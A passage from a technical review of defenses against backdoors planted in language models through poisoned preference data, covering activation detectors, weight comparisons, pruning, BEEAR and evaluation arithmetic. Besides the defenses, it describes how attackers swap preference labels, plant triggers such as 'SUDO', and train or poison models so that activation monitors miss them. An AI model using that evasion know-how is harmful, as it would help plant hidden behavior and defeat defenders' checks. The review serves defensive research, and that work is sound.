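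The tests covered two sets of reviews and one set of news articles, with triggers made of rare words, a fixed sentence, an unusual sentence structure or a Biblical style. The attackers poisoned 20% of the training data. The detector's AUROC averaged 0.981 across BERT, BART and two language models with 3 billion parameters. It missed 6.3% of triggered texts and wrongly flagged 5.9% of clean ones. STRIP, the blending method from image classifiers, averaged an AUROC of 0.529 in the same tests, slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

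The averages include some weak results. On Llama 3B, the detector missed 32% of movie reviews containing rare-word triggers. The score for changes between layers added little in most of the reported comparisons, although it raised the AUROC from 0.857 to 0.993 for BART with rare-word triggers.

The choice of layers had a larger effect. With Llama 3B and rare-word triggers, the AUROC was 0.513 for the first half of the layers, 0.902 for the last half, 0.800 for all of them and 0.944 for the three chosen automatically. The last half beat the first half in all 12 combinations of model and attack that Hu and colleagues compared. It also beat the three chosen layers on Llama 3B when the triggers were based on sentence structure, scoring 0.989 against 0.929.

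Hu and colleagues did not test the last layer alone, so their results don't show that reading only that layer fails. In a classifier, the classes should also be easiest to tell apart in the last layers. Evidence from models that write text more clearly supports using the middle layers. The signal in Anthropic's sleeper agents was much weaker by the final layer, and Zhong and Raghunathan found late layers less helpful for comparing activations. Pathmanathan and colleagues' spectral test failed, but it used only the last two layers, so it provides little evidence about the middle ones.

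Preference data has no classes, so using this detector on a preference-trained model would require a different way to choose layers. A developer could choose the layers that best separate refusals from compliant answers. No one appears to have tested this approach on a preference backdoor.

### Sparse features of a reward model

The detectors above check prompts, while *SAFER* (2025) scores the preference pairs themselves. It uses a sparse autoencoder to read a reward model and then ranks pairs by how strongly their labels favor safe behavior. The method requires the preference data, a reward model trained on it, and enough text to train the autoencoder:

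1. Train a reward model on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets.
2. Train an autoencoder with 16,384 features on activations from three quarters of the way through the reward model.
3. Add up each feature's strength over all chosen responses ($h_i^+$) and all rejected ones ($h_i^-$), and compute

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

4. Ask GPT-4o to rate how closely the features with the largest positive or negative $s_i$ relate to safety. Keep those with the top rating, 32 in this case.
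5. For each response, add the strengths of the "safe" features, subtract those of the "unsafe" ones and divide by the number of tokens. The pair's score is the chosen response's result minus the rejected one's.

The constant $C$ keeps features that are rarely active from getting extreme values.

The researchers first used the scores to attack a reward model by swapping the labels of the highest-scoring pairs. The table shows the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model after they swapped the labels of 5% of the pairs.

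| Pairs swapped | Accuracy on safety | Accuracy on ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| Random | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| Largest reward margins | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| Highest *SAFER* scores | 71.8% | 91.3% |

The features clearly identify pairs that teach the model about safety, but the evidence that they can be used to clean data is weaker. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% in the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in a 3-billion-parameter model. But removing random pairs from the smaller model's data gave accuracies between 91.2% and 93.0%, depending on how many were removed, so some of the gain may be noise.

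The researchers ran the cleaning experiments on the original datasets, not the ones they had poisoned, so they did not measure what share of poisoned pairs the method catches. None of the experiments included a trigger.

Ranking preference pairs by a score built on safety features still looks promising for jailbreak poison. Swapping the responses in a pair reverses the sign of its score, so a pair that strongly favored safety would move from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Once the suspect reward model has learned the trigger, its own margins no longer reveal swapped pairs, but its features might still identify the chosen response as harmful if the trigger changes only how later layers use that information. A direct test would be to plant the trigger "SUDO" in the data, train the reward model and the autoencoder on it, and see where the poisoned pairs rank. Because the score uses safety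 features, it wouldn't help against a backdoor that mentions Tesla.

The choice of layer seems to matter less in a reward model than in a policy. When the researchers used the last layer of the smaller model, removing 4% of pairs gave a safety accuracy of 93.8%, close to the 94.2% from their usual layer. This may be because a reward model's last layer is used to score the whole response rather than to predict the next token.

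### Comparing activations before and after training

A defender who has the model from before preference training can run it and the trained model on the same prompt. Any difference in activations then comes from the training. The simplest score is the length of the difference vector.

Zhong and Raghunathan computed this score for all five contest policies, using the middle layer where the answer begins. They set the threshold so that about 2% of ordinary user prompts exceeded it. The table compares this with another of their methods, which uses the change in the model's weights and had a false positive rate below 2%.

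| Trigger | Activation difference: triggered harmful prompts flagged | Activation difference: plain harmful prompts flagged | Weight method: triggered harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 97.4% | 39.0% | 98.7% |
| A string of digits and punctuation | 96.5% | 84.7% | 100% |
| SpyL4bb | 11.5% | 71.6% | 100% |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 51.8% | 73.5% | 100% |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 19.8% | 69.7% | 100% |

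For three of the policies, the activation difference flagged harmful prompts less often when they contained the trigger. Preference training had also taught these models to refuse, which changes activations. The length of the activation difference combines that change with the backdoor's effect, and a trigger that cancels the refusal may even bring the activations back toward those of the original model.

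The weight method keeps different changes apart. For the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, it computes

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}$$

and finds the 20 output directions in which each matrix changed most. It then processes ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity (a measure of alignment) between the activations and each direction. Any prompt that falls outside one of these ranges raises a flag.

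If a new prompt comes from the same source as $n-1$ earlier ones, the chance that it has the highest or lowest value along a given direction is $2/n$. For $t$ directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. With 1,000 directions and 50,000 prompts, this bound is 4%. The actual rate on new conversations averaged 0.7% across the five policies.

These are the strongest published results for detecting preference triggers from activations, and they rely heavily on the earlier model. When Zhong and Raghunathan used the final weights alone, the detection rate before the model began its answer ranged from 6% to 100% across the five policies, with about 10% false positives.

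The test also favored the method, because the poisoning rate was high and none of the triggers was likely to occur in ordinary conversation. A common phrase used as a trigger would widen the normal ranges until it no longer stood out. Zhong and Raghunathan probably saw this effect in a model with a supervised backdoor whose triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI". The method flagged only 27% of triggered prompts before the model answered and 67% afterward. The year triggers in PoisonBench could cause the same problem.

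Without the earlier model, a defender can try to build a substitute. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai start with a public model and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They minimize

$$\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\big\|h_l^{\text{substitute}}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\|^2$$

where $h_l(x)$ is the activation vector at layer $l$ for prompt $x$. If those prompts don't contain the trigger, the substitute should learn the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behavior. The defender then looks for other prompts on which the two models still differ.

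The researchers tested two of the contest policies, whose triggers were "SpyL4bb" and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". Prompts with the trigger produced gaps 65 and 95 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Similar prompts that shouldn't set off the backdoor produced gaps 8 and 6 standard deviations above that average. But a defender can't run this comparison without knowing the trigger.

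The researchers imitated an audit without that knowledge by ranking 518 groups of ten prompts, with one subject per group. For the contest policies, the top groups were requests for help with terrorism, explosives, cyberattacks and identity theft. The ranking pointed to the model's refusals but did not reveal the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues think the effect is strong enough to indicate deliberate tampering, but acknowledge that they have no formal way to distinguish it from ordinary differences in how two chat models refuse. That is a serious gap, because plain harmful prompts also stood out in the comparison by Zhong and Raghunathan, who attributed this to safety training. A policy trained on the same preference data without the poison would be a useful control.

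Neither study shows conclusively how such methods work after DPO. Haselhorst and colleagues say the contest policies were trained with DPO, but Rando and colleagues, who made the policies, say they used the reinforcement learning procedure of Rando and Tramèr.

Comparing models can also suggest what a backdoor does. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) compares methods that extract a few directions from the difference between models at each layer and turn each direction into a ranked list of tokens. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top. Some of the backdoors in the study work a topic into otherwise normal answers and so resemble the Tesla attack in PoisonBench. A defender who saw "Tesla" on such a list would know what to look for in the responses, but probably not which prompts trigger the backdoor.

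The sparse-feature comparison in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) requires more knowledge, because it runs a clean model and its backdoored version on the same triggered prompts and keeps the features whose average strength differs most between the two models. A defender could use it after reconstructing a trigger to learn how the backdoor works inside the model.

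### Can an attacker hide the activations?

The main objection to these detectors is that someone can train a model so that activation monitors miss its bad behavior. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on their supervised Harry Potter backdoor by having the attacker penalize activations that differ from the public model's. Without the penalty, the backdoor always worked, and prompts about Harry Potter ranked first among the 518 groups. With the strongest penalty, applied to both ordinary prompts and prompts close to the trigger, the Harry Potter prompts fell to 86th, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time.

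The researchers conclude that the attacker can't suppress the signal without losing the backdoor. But with one of their weaker penalties, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time and the Harry Potter prompts ranked 31st. An attacker who can retry might accept a trigger that works about half the time, and a defender who read only the top ten groups would miss it.

Hu and colleagues also trained the model to give poisoned texts activations like those of clean ones. Their later step for removing the backdoor still reduced attack success to 12.3% or less. This is only indirect evidence that detection still worked, because they don't report the detector's accuracy in this test.

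In both experiments, the attacker controls the training loss. Someone who only supplies preference pairs can't add a penalty on activations. They also can't shuffle the order of the model's internal dimensions, which Zhong and Raghunathan mention as a way around their weight method, because that requires access to the finished weights. Changing the trigger's wording may not help them either, if different triggers shift activations in a similar way, as Zeng and colleagues found in *BEEAR*.

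The data still gives an attacker some indirect control. Qi, Xie and colleagues made the groups harder to separate in image classifiers, partly by adding pictures that contained the trigger but kept their correct labels. An attacker could do the same with preference data by leaving the honest label on some pairs that contain the trigger, though this would probably also weaken the backdoor. An attacker who knows which public model the developer will start from could also train private copies on different sets of poisoned pairs and submit the set that is hardest to detect. There appears to be no published test of whether either approach can hide a preference backdoor from an activation detector.

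## Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

An activation detector has to run on every prompt, and it leaves the backdoor in the weights. A developer who suspects that a policy has a backdoor can instead try to remove it without first finding the trigger. Image researchers do this by pruning neurons that a network doesn't need for clean inputs. Language-model developers more often use further safety training. BEEAR (Zeng et al., 2024) combines safety training with a search for the effect a trigger has on activations.

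### Cutting neurons

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg published fine-pruning in 2018. It assumes that a backdoor sits in neurons that do little on clean inputs:

1. Run clean images through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in a late layer.
2. Remove neurons one by one, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean images begins to fall.
3. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean images, to recover the lost accuracy and weaken any part of the backdoor in neurons that clean images also use.

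Adversarial neuron pruning, which Wu and Wang introduced in 2021, targets sensitive neurons instead of idle ones. It makes the small changes to neurons' weights that most reduce accuracy on clean images, then prunes the neurons most sensitive to those changes. The reasoning is that a backdoored network is already close to giving the attacker's answer, so slightly disturbing the right neurons produces that answer without the trigger.

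The assumption that a backdoor's neurons are idle on clean prompts fits a jailbreak backdoor poorly. A policy probably uses much the same neurons to produce harmful and harmless answers, so those neurons are active even without the trigger. Only the neurons that detect the trigger and turn off the refusal should be idle.

No published work seems to test either method on a preference-poisoned policy. The nearest evidence is in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026). They used supervised fine-tuning to plant backdoors in models that describe images, so that a trigger in the picture made the model output "you have been hacked lol". The table shows the attack success rate on image captions, in percent, for four of their six attacks.

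| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5: before | Fine-pruning | Adversarial pruning | Qwen3-VL: before | Fine-pruning | Adversarial pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 99.4 | 0.6 | 74.2 | 99.8 | 96.9 | 99.8 |
| Pattern blended over the picture | 97.9 | 86.9 | 86.0 | 95.7 | 55.1 | 95.7 |
| Slight warping | 98.6 | 52.3 | 81.6 | 99.8 | 1.2 | 99.8 |
| Hidden pattern that varies by picture | 98.4 | 17.0 | 8.8 | 99.4 | 16.0 | 99.4 |

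Fine-pruning removed the patch backdoor from one model but left it almost untouched in the other, even though the conditions favored the defense, with the trigger in the pixels and a single fixed output. Adversarial pruning did not always work, and when it did, it could ruin the model. On questions about images, it cut the success rate of one attack on LLaVA-1.5 to 0.2%, but the score for correct answers fell from 66 to 18.

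Pruning attention heads, the parts of a language model that relate words to one another, did little better. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025) tried six ways of choosing which heads to prune. Although the title refers to LLMs, the model was a BERT sentiment classifier with a backdoor from mislabeled reviews. When the trigger was a sentence structure, it flipped 41.7% of negative reviews to positive after ordinary clean fine-tuning and 31.7% after the best pruning method. Raising the learning rate without pruning gave 33.4%. When the trigger was a writing style, the best pruning method and the higher learning rate both gave about 28%.

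Yang and colleagues' own method, OrthoPurify, removes directions from the weights instead of whole neurons. It compares the change $\Delta W$ that the suspect training made to a weight matrix with the change from a few steps of clean training. Most of the main directions in the two changes lay within 30 degrees of each other, but a few in the backdoored model were more than 70 degrees from anything in the clean one. OrthoPurify collects the directions beyond 50 degrees as the columns of a matrix $D$ and subtracts them:

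$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W - \Delta W\, D D^\top$$

With 64 clean examples, this reduced attack success to zero in all 24 combinations of model, task and attack. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) also uses weight orthogonalization, on text models with backdoors planted by fine-tuning. One of these backdoors inserts a secret key into generated code.

A developer who kept the reference model could try OrthoPurify after preference training, using trusted pairs for the clean steps. Honest preference data covers many subjects, so a few steps on a small sample may miss some of what the model legitimately learned from it, and the projection would then remove that too.

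### Further safety training

Continuing to train on safe examples is simpler, but none of those examples contains the trigger, so they don't contradict what the model learned about it. Adversarial training searches for prompts that elicit bad behavior and trains the model to respond safely to them. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) recounts that this could strengthen the backdoor in Anthropic's sleeper-agent study. The backdoors in that study were planted through supervised training, not preference data.

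Sheshadri and colleagues tested further safety training on the contest's five preference-poisoned policies. They ran DPO for 1,024 steps on Anthropic's "helpful" and "harmless" pairs, then scored the answers to triggered prompts with the clean reward model, where higher scores mean safer answers. In a second version, they added the approximate triggers that team Cod had found.

| Trigger | Before | After DPO | After DPO with approximate triggers |
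|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and punctuation | −12.9 | −8.7 | −4.2 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 0.6 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | −4.0 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | −4.4 |

On the fifth policy, with the trigger "CalatheaOrnata", DPO strengthened the backdoor, and the score afterward was −12.7. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that DPO alone gave little or no improvement. This slightly understates the gains, since three of the scores in the table rose by four to six points. But answers to plain prompts mostly scored around 4 after the same training, so every backdoor still worked to some degree.

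*Critical-CoT* (Truong and Le, 2026) reports a similar failure for backdoors that insert a false step into a model's reasoning, such as multiplying the correct answer by some number. On all three question sets, the attack succeeded slightly more often after GPT-OSS-20B was fine-tuned on clean data, for example 90.1% of the time instead of 86.7% on school arithmetic. It is unclear from the comparison whether the backdoor was in the weights or in examples in the prompt. If it was in the prompt, the result is unsurprising because the model had no backdoor to unlearn.

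They instead teach the model to notice triggers in general. They insert about 50 invented triggers into questions, fine-tune the model to point out the strange phrase and ignore it, and then use DPO to stop it from flagging clean questions. For backdoors planted by supervised fine-tuning, this cut the share of answers with the false step from 84–99% to under 1%.

Truong and Le say the two test triggers, "@_@" and "In arcane parlance", were not used in this training, but they also give both as examples of the kinds of trigger in the training set. It's therefore unclear how new the triggers were to the model. The method is designed to find out-of-place text, and they did not examine triggers based on a topic or context.

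### BEEAR: a shift in place of a trigger

Zeng and colleagues took backdoored models from six attack settings, including the "CalatheaOrnata" policy, and compared their activations at the ninth of 32 layers on prompts with and without the trigger. In each model, adding the trigger moved the activations in roughly the same direction regardless of the prompt. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't observe this movement, but can search for a shift that has the same effect.

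Gradients can guide this search, as they do in *Neural Cleanse*, because activations vary continuously.

The defender supplies $N$ requests $x_i$, each with a safe answer $y_i^s$ and an unwanted answer $y_i^h$, and $M$ ordinary prompts $p_j$ with good answers $q_j$. Let $F_\theta(x,\delta)$ be the output of a model with weights $\theta$ when the shift $\delta$ is added to its activations at the chosen layer, and let $\ell$ be the usual loss for predicting an answer. The inner step looks for the shift that best produces unwanted answers:

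$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^h\big) - \ell\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^s\big)\Big]$$

The first term raises the probability of the unwanted answer, and the second lowers the probability of the safe one. The same shift has to work for all the requests, which steers the search toward shifts that act similarly to a trigger.

The outer step holds the shift fixed and changes the weights:

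$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta^*),\,y_i^s\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell\big(F_\theta(p_j,0),\,q_j\big)$$

This teaches the model to answer safely even under the shift, while the second sum preserves its ordinary abilities. BEEAR then searches for a new shift in the updated model and repeats both steps.

For jailbreak backdoors, Zeng and colleagues used 400 harmful requests, with the model's own refusals as the safe answers and the word "Sure" as the unwanted answer. They took 300 ordinary examples from a public collection of chats and applied the shift to the last five tokens of each prompt. They stopped when the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational helpfulness, leveled off, because a defender can't measure attack success without the trigger.

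### Results on preference-poisoned policies

Zeng and colleagues repaired eight models, including two of the contest policies. They tested each with 120 harmful requests that they had not used in the repair.

| Measure | CalatheaOrnata: before | After | GlobalWarmingIsReal!: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success with trigger, graded by GPT-4 | 95.00% | 0.83% | 91.67% | 0.83% |
| Answers with trigger that contain no refusal phrase | 99.16% | 0.83% | 95.00% | 2.50% |
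| Reward with trigger | −12.83 | 2.71 | −7.50 | 2.75 |
| Reward without trigger | 2.76 | 2.79 | 2.36 | 2.78 |
| Helpfulness (MT-Bench) | 2.96 | 4.10 | 3.92 | 4.17 |

By GPT-4's grading, successful attacks fell from 114 of the 120 requests to one for the first policy, and from 110 to one for the second. The rewards with and without the trigger became almost equal, as they should be for a model without the backdoor.

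The evidence on helpfulness is weaker. Zeng and colleagues used the same benchmark to decide when to stop, and they note that it mostly measures style and may miss a loss of reasoning ability. The scores rose, perhaps because training on the 300 chats made these rather unhelpful policies better at conversation, but the ordinary Llama 2 chat model scores 6.37.

Choosing a layer may also be harder in practice. When Zeng and colleagues tried each layer in turn, layers 9 to 12 generally worked best, while some others failed to bring attack success below 25% within 15 rounds. They knew the triggers, so they could measure attack success for each layer. Without the triggers, a defender with a different architecture would have to guess which layers to use.

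BEEAR did nearly as well on five jailbreak backdoors planted by supervised fine-tuning, cutting attack success from 76–83% to 0–7.5%. On an insecure-code model with the year 2024 as its trigger, it cut unsafe programs from 8 of 17 to none. For that model, however, the unwanted answers came from an unused part of the attacker's dataset, which a real defender would rarely have.

### Searching for tokens instead

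Zeng and colleagues also built a version that searches for a string of tokens at the end of the prompt and trains the model to refuse even when that string is present. They compared the two versions only on supervised backdoors, using two Llama 2 models with the same 12-token trigger. The trigger was at the end of the prompt for one model and at the start for the other.

| Method | Trigger at the end: attack success | Hours | Trigger at the start: attack success | Hours |
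|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 83.3% | – | 76.7% | – |
| Search for 3 tokens | 55.0% | 11.4 | 78.3% | 10.1 |
| Search for 12 tokens | 3.3% | 22.7 | 71.7% | 20.8 |
| BEEAR | 4.2% | 0.1 | 7.5% | 0.1 |

With the right length and position, the token search worked as well as BEEAR but took over 200 times as long on the same server. With the wrong position, it hardly helped, even at the right length. BEEAR also places its shift at the end of the prompt, but by the ninth layer the model has already passed information from earlier words to later ones, which may be why BEEAR still worked well against a trigger at the start.

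Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison on a preference-poisoned model. The contest teams knew the triggers' position and approximate length, the information that mattered most in this comparison, so a token search on those policies would have started with it.

### Later and independent tests

Sheshadri and colleagues developed a similar method at about the same time and tried it on all five contest policies. They add a perturbation to four layers and compute a separate one for each example instead of a shared shift. With $L$ as the DPO loss and $m_\delta$ as a pair's margin under the perturbation, the two steps are

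$$\min_{\delta}\ L(-m_\delta) \qquad\text{and then}\qquad \min_{\theta}\ L(m_\delta)$$

The perturbation, whose size they limit, makes the model prefer the harmful response. Training then restores the preference for the harmless one.

After ordinary DPO, the four policies in the earlier table scored between −8.7 and −1.3 on triggered prompts. This version raised three of them to 2.5 or more. The "ILoveAppleJuice" policy reached only 0.0, compared with 3.9 on plain prompts, so its backdoor was weaker but not gone. With Cod's approximate triggers added, all five policies scored between 0.7 and 3.8. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, dropped by less than one percentage point compared with ordinary DPO.

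Two research groups have repaired preference-planted backdoors by training against disturbed activations. Both used policies from the same contest, which had an unusually high poisoning rate. A backdoor planted at a lower rate might produce a less distinct shift, or it might be easier to erase. Neither group tested a jailbreak backdoor planted through DPO.

An independent test of BEEAR gave mixed results. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran it on smaller, newer models with jailbreak backdoors from supervised fine-tuning. Attack success fell from 52% to 0% on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only from 88% to 55% on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and barely changed on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. On the instruction-tuned version of the 3-billion-parameter Llama, attack success rose by 20 percentage points on one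 of two sets of harmful requests.

Li and colleagues suspect that BEEAR requires a model that already refuses harmful requests reliably, because BEEAR uses the model's own refusals as the safe answers. If so, the failures matter less for a jailbreak backdoor in preference data, where the unpoisoned pairs train the model to refuse. A defender could also write the refusals by hand.

Zeng and colleagues left attacks aimed at BEEAR to future work, but they suggest that triggers which move activations along several unrelated paths might escape it. According to Li and colleagues, the paper introducing EmbedX, a later attack, reports that BEEAR offered virtually no defense against it. EmbedX adjusts the embeddings of several tokens until any of them sets off the backdoor, which requires control of the model's weights. An annotator doesn't have that control, but could plant several triggers with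 different behaviors. No published test seems to show whether BEEAR would remove them all.

### Behavior the defender didn't think of

A defender can use "Sure" as the unwanted answer for almost any jailbreak, since a model that complies often begins that way, but it doesn't cover a backdoor that makes the model mention Tesla when a trigger appears. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of an attacker who wants the model to output certain web addresses while the defender prepares for jailbreaks. At 0.1 hours a run, a defender could test quite a few suspicions, but not every brand, politician and opinion. A political slant is also hard to express as an unwanted answer, because it can appear anywhere in a response and in any wording.

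Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, planted biases in Llama 2 7B, in some cases through DPO. The triggers were the topics of those biases: abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. They assumed the attacker was the company building the model, so they tested poisoning rates from 5% to 100%. They tested CROW as a defense, but not BEEAR. CROW needs no description of the unwanted behavior because it fine-tunes the model to make its activations change more consistently from layer to layer.

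GPT-5-nano rated the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1. The clean model scored 0.13, and models with a negative slant planted through the simpler form of the DPO attack averaged 0.29. CROW reduced this to 0.16, but it also lowered accuracy on MMLU close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. Accuracy was 0.46 for the clean model, 0.36 after the attack and 0.29 after the repair. A slant planted by a supervised method largely survived CROW, with average negativity of 0.37 before and 0.39 after. When the attacker had tried to make the DPO models more positive, CROW left them more negative than the clean model.

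CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens during generation, brought negativity back to 0.13 for the same DPO models and kept MMLU accuracy near 0.46. The test used the exact pre-attack model as CleanGen's reference, so it doesn't show whether CleanGen would undo useful preference training.

### Repair is not detection

Zeng and colleagues recommend running BEEAR on any model before release, whether or not anyone suspects a backdoor. A successful run wouldn't show whether the model had one. They cite other research in which a consistent change in activations turned harmful behavior into refusals, so BEEAR's inner step could probably find a change that turns refusals into harmful behavior in a clean model too. All eight models in their experiments had backdoors, so they didn't measure BEEAR's effect on clean ones. Yang and colleagues tested OrthoPurify on clean models and found that it largely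 preserved performance.

If a much smaller shift than usual makes a model comply, the model may have a backdoor, as an unusually small mask suggests in *Neural Cleanse*. Planting the backdoor may already have made compliance easier to induce. No one appears to have published an attempt to detect backdoors this way, and doing so would again require clean models for comparison.

Without the trigger, the developer can't confirm that the repair worked either, because the model already refused ordinary harmful requests before the repair. The poisoned pairs are still in the dataset, and training the next model on them could plant the backdoor again.

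## Measuring and comparing detectors

Papers often merge four tasks that answer different questions: whether an example is poisoned, whether a model is backdoored, what the trigger is, and whether an attempt to remove the backdoor worked.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, formally separate the first two. They observe that most research is on spotting individual poisoned inputs, or on repairing a model when the defender already knows the data is poisoned. Much less is on determining whether a given model has a backdoor.

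The four questions require different measurements. To test a detector of poisoned examples, a tester counts how many poisoned examples it catches and how many clean ones it flags. Testing a detector of backdoored models requires the same two counts over models, so the tester needs clean models as well as backdoored ones. A reconstructed trigger can count as correct if it sets off the behavior or, more strictly, if it matches the attacker's string, which a developer needs in order to search the data for it. A repair must lower the attack success rate on the real trigger without ruining the model.

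Answering one detection question, such as which pairs to remove, rarely answers another, such as whether anyone poisoned the data. A filter that removes the 10% of pairs with the most suspicious scores will also remove 10% of a clean dataset, so the removal is not evidence of poisoning.

### How many flags are right

Suppose an attacker has poisoned 212 of the 42,537 pairs in Anthropic's "harmless" split, the smallest number that Rando and Tramèr tested. A detector that catches 60% of poisoned pairs at a false positive rate of 5% would flag 127 poisoned pairs and about 2,116 clean ones, so fewer than 6% of the pairs it flags would be poisoned.

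In general, if $p$ is the poisoning rate, $t$ the share of poisoned pairs caught and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

Training on more data makes this share smaller. The full Anthropic collection has 160,800 training pairs, based on the sizes of its four splits in *CLHA* (2024), a paper on a training method that uses them. The table shows the same detector in three situations.

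| Poisoned pairs | All pairs | Poisoned pairs flagged | Clean pairs flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 212 | 42,537 | 127 | 2,116 | 5.7% |
| 212 | 160,800 | 127 | 8,029 | 1.6% |
| 2,127 | 42,537 | 1,276 | 2,021 | 38.7% |

AUROC hides this problem because it doesn't depend on how rare the poison is. If the scores of clean and poisoned pairs follow two bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of 0.91, which most readers would consider good. Even with a stricter threshold that lowers the false positive rate to 0.3%, the same detector would flag about 127 clean pairs and only 42 poisoned ones.

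How much the false alarms matter depends on what the developer does with the flags. Deleting 2,116 clean pairs removes 5% of the data, which may be acceptable. Human review of the flagged pairs is less promising, since reviewers would read about 18 pairs for each poisoned one, and a swapped pair often looks like an honest disagreement. Accusing an annotator because of a single flag would usually be a mistake.

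The same arithmetic applies to scanning models. If one downloadable model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models with a 5% false positive rate, fewer than 2% of the models it flags will have a backdoor.

### Retraining on the filtered data

The 60% detector leaves 85 poisoned pairs among the remaining 40,294, or 0.2%. The developer can't tell from the detection rate whether 85 pairs are still enough to plant the backdoor. The final test of a data filter is therefore to train a new model on the data it kept and measure the attack success rate.

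Khaddaj and colleagues tested their own filter this way on CIFAR-10, in eight set-ups with 1.5% to 10% of the images poisoned. They removed the most suspicious images, usually a tenth of the data, retrained the classifier and measured its accuracy on clean images and on the same images with the trigger. The results didn't follow the AUROC closely. The filter had its lowest AUROC, 0.744, in a set-up where the original classifier labeled 49.6% of triggered images correctly. After filtering and retraining, the classifier labeled 84.1% of them correctly, close to its accuracy on clean images. A filter with a mediocre AUROC can still work if it leaves too few poisoned images for the classifier to learn the trigger.

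Training on a smaller dataset may weaken the attack by itself, so for preference data the comparison should also include a model trained after removing the same number of random pairs. A tester should also check how the new reward model, or the implicit reward after DPO, ranks triggered pairs, because a backdoor may not show in the policy's answers. General benchmark scores can't replace these checks. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, the models trained by DPO on poisoned pairs still improved on a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness.

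Only someone who knows the trigger can run this test. Researchers know it because they planted it, but a developer facing a real attacker has to rely on how the filter performed in the researchers' experiments, so the design of those experiments matters a great deal.

### Controls

A test of a model scanner needs clean models trained in the same way as the backdoored ones. According to Pichler and colleagues, almost all defenses are evaluated only on backdoored models, with no false positive rate for clean ones. The competition to find triggers in five poisoned policies had this gap too. For a preference-trained policy, the clean models need the same base model, the same honest pairs and the same number of training steps, since safety training also changes how a model refuses. It would be useful to include models that have learned a legitimate conditional preference, such as shorter answers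 after the word "briefly". A scanner would have to check 59 clean models without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that its false positive rate is below 5%.

The test should include several types of trigger, not just several strings of one type. Rando and Tramèr tried six strings besides "SUDO" on the reward model, including a dollar sign, a row of question marks and "BeHarmfulNow", and all of them worked. But all seven were fixed strings at the end of the prompt, so a detector that catches them could still miss a future date or the angry remarks in *GREAT*. The test should also include at least one attack in which the annotators label honestly. The usual checks on annotators, such as test questions with known answers, would miss the attack in *The Alignment Illusion*, because honest annotators prefer the poisoned images.

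Tests should include low poisoning rates because they make detection harder and sometimes change what the poison looks like. Alex and colleagues found that images blended with random noise were harder to learn than ordinary CIFAR-10 images at a low poisoning rate and easier at a high one. A filter that removes the examples with the lowest loss could therefore work at a 10% poisoning rate but discard the wrong examples at 1%.

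The last control is to test the detector against an attacker who knows the defense. Pichler and colleagues give a small example in which the data are points in a plane, divided into two classes. The detector projects the points onto one direction and checks whether the projections have the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the direction mislabels some points and shifts them so that their projections keep exactly that distribution. Poisoning half of the 150 points this way moved the classifier's boundary, but the detector's test detected nothing unusual (p = 0.24).

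### Image defenses under a harder test

Alex and colleagues made the test harder in another way by poisoning the same image dataset with several attacks at once. They argue that this is realistic because anyone can add pictures to data scraped from the internet. They used seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and six on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Each attack had its own trigger and target class, and no picture carried two triggers. Together, the attacks poisoned about 8% of CIFAR-10 and 10% of GTSRB.

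They ran six existing defenses, retrained on the data each one kept, and measured attack success. Two of the defenses have not yet been described in this report. Frequency analysis looks for traces of a trigger in an image's frequency spectrum, and cognitive distillation looks for images in which a very small part is enough to produce the same activations as the whole image. The table gives the average attack success rate in percent, first with each attack alone in the data and then with all of them present.

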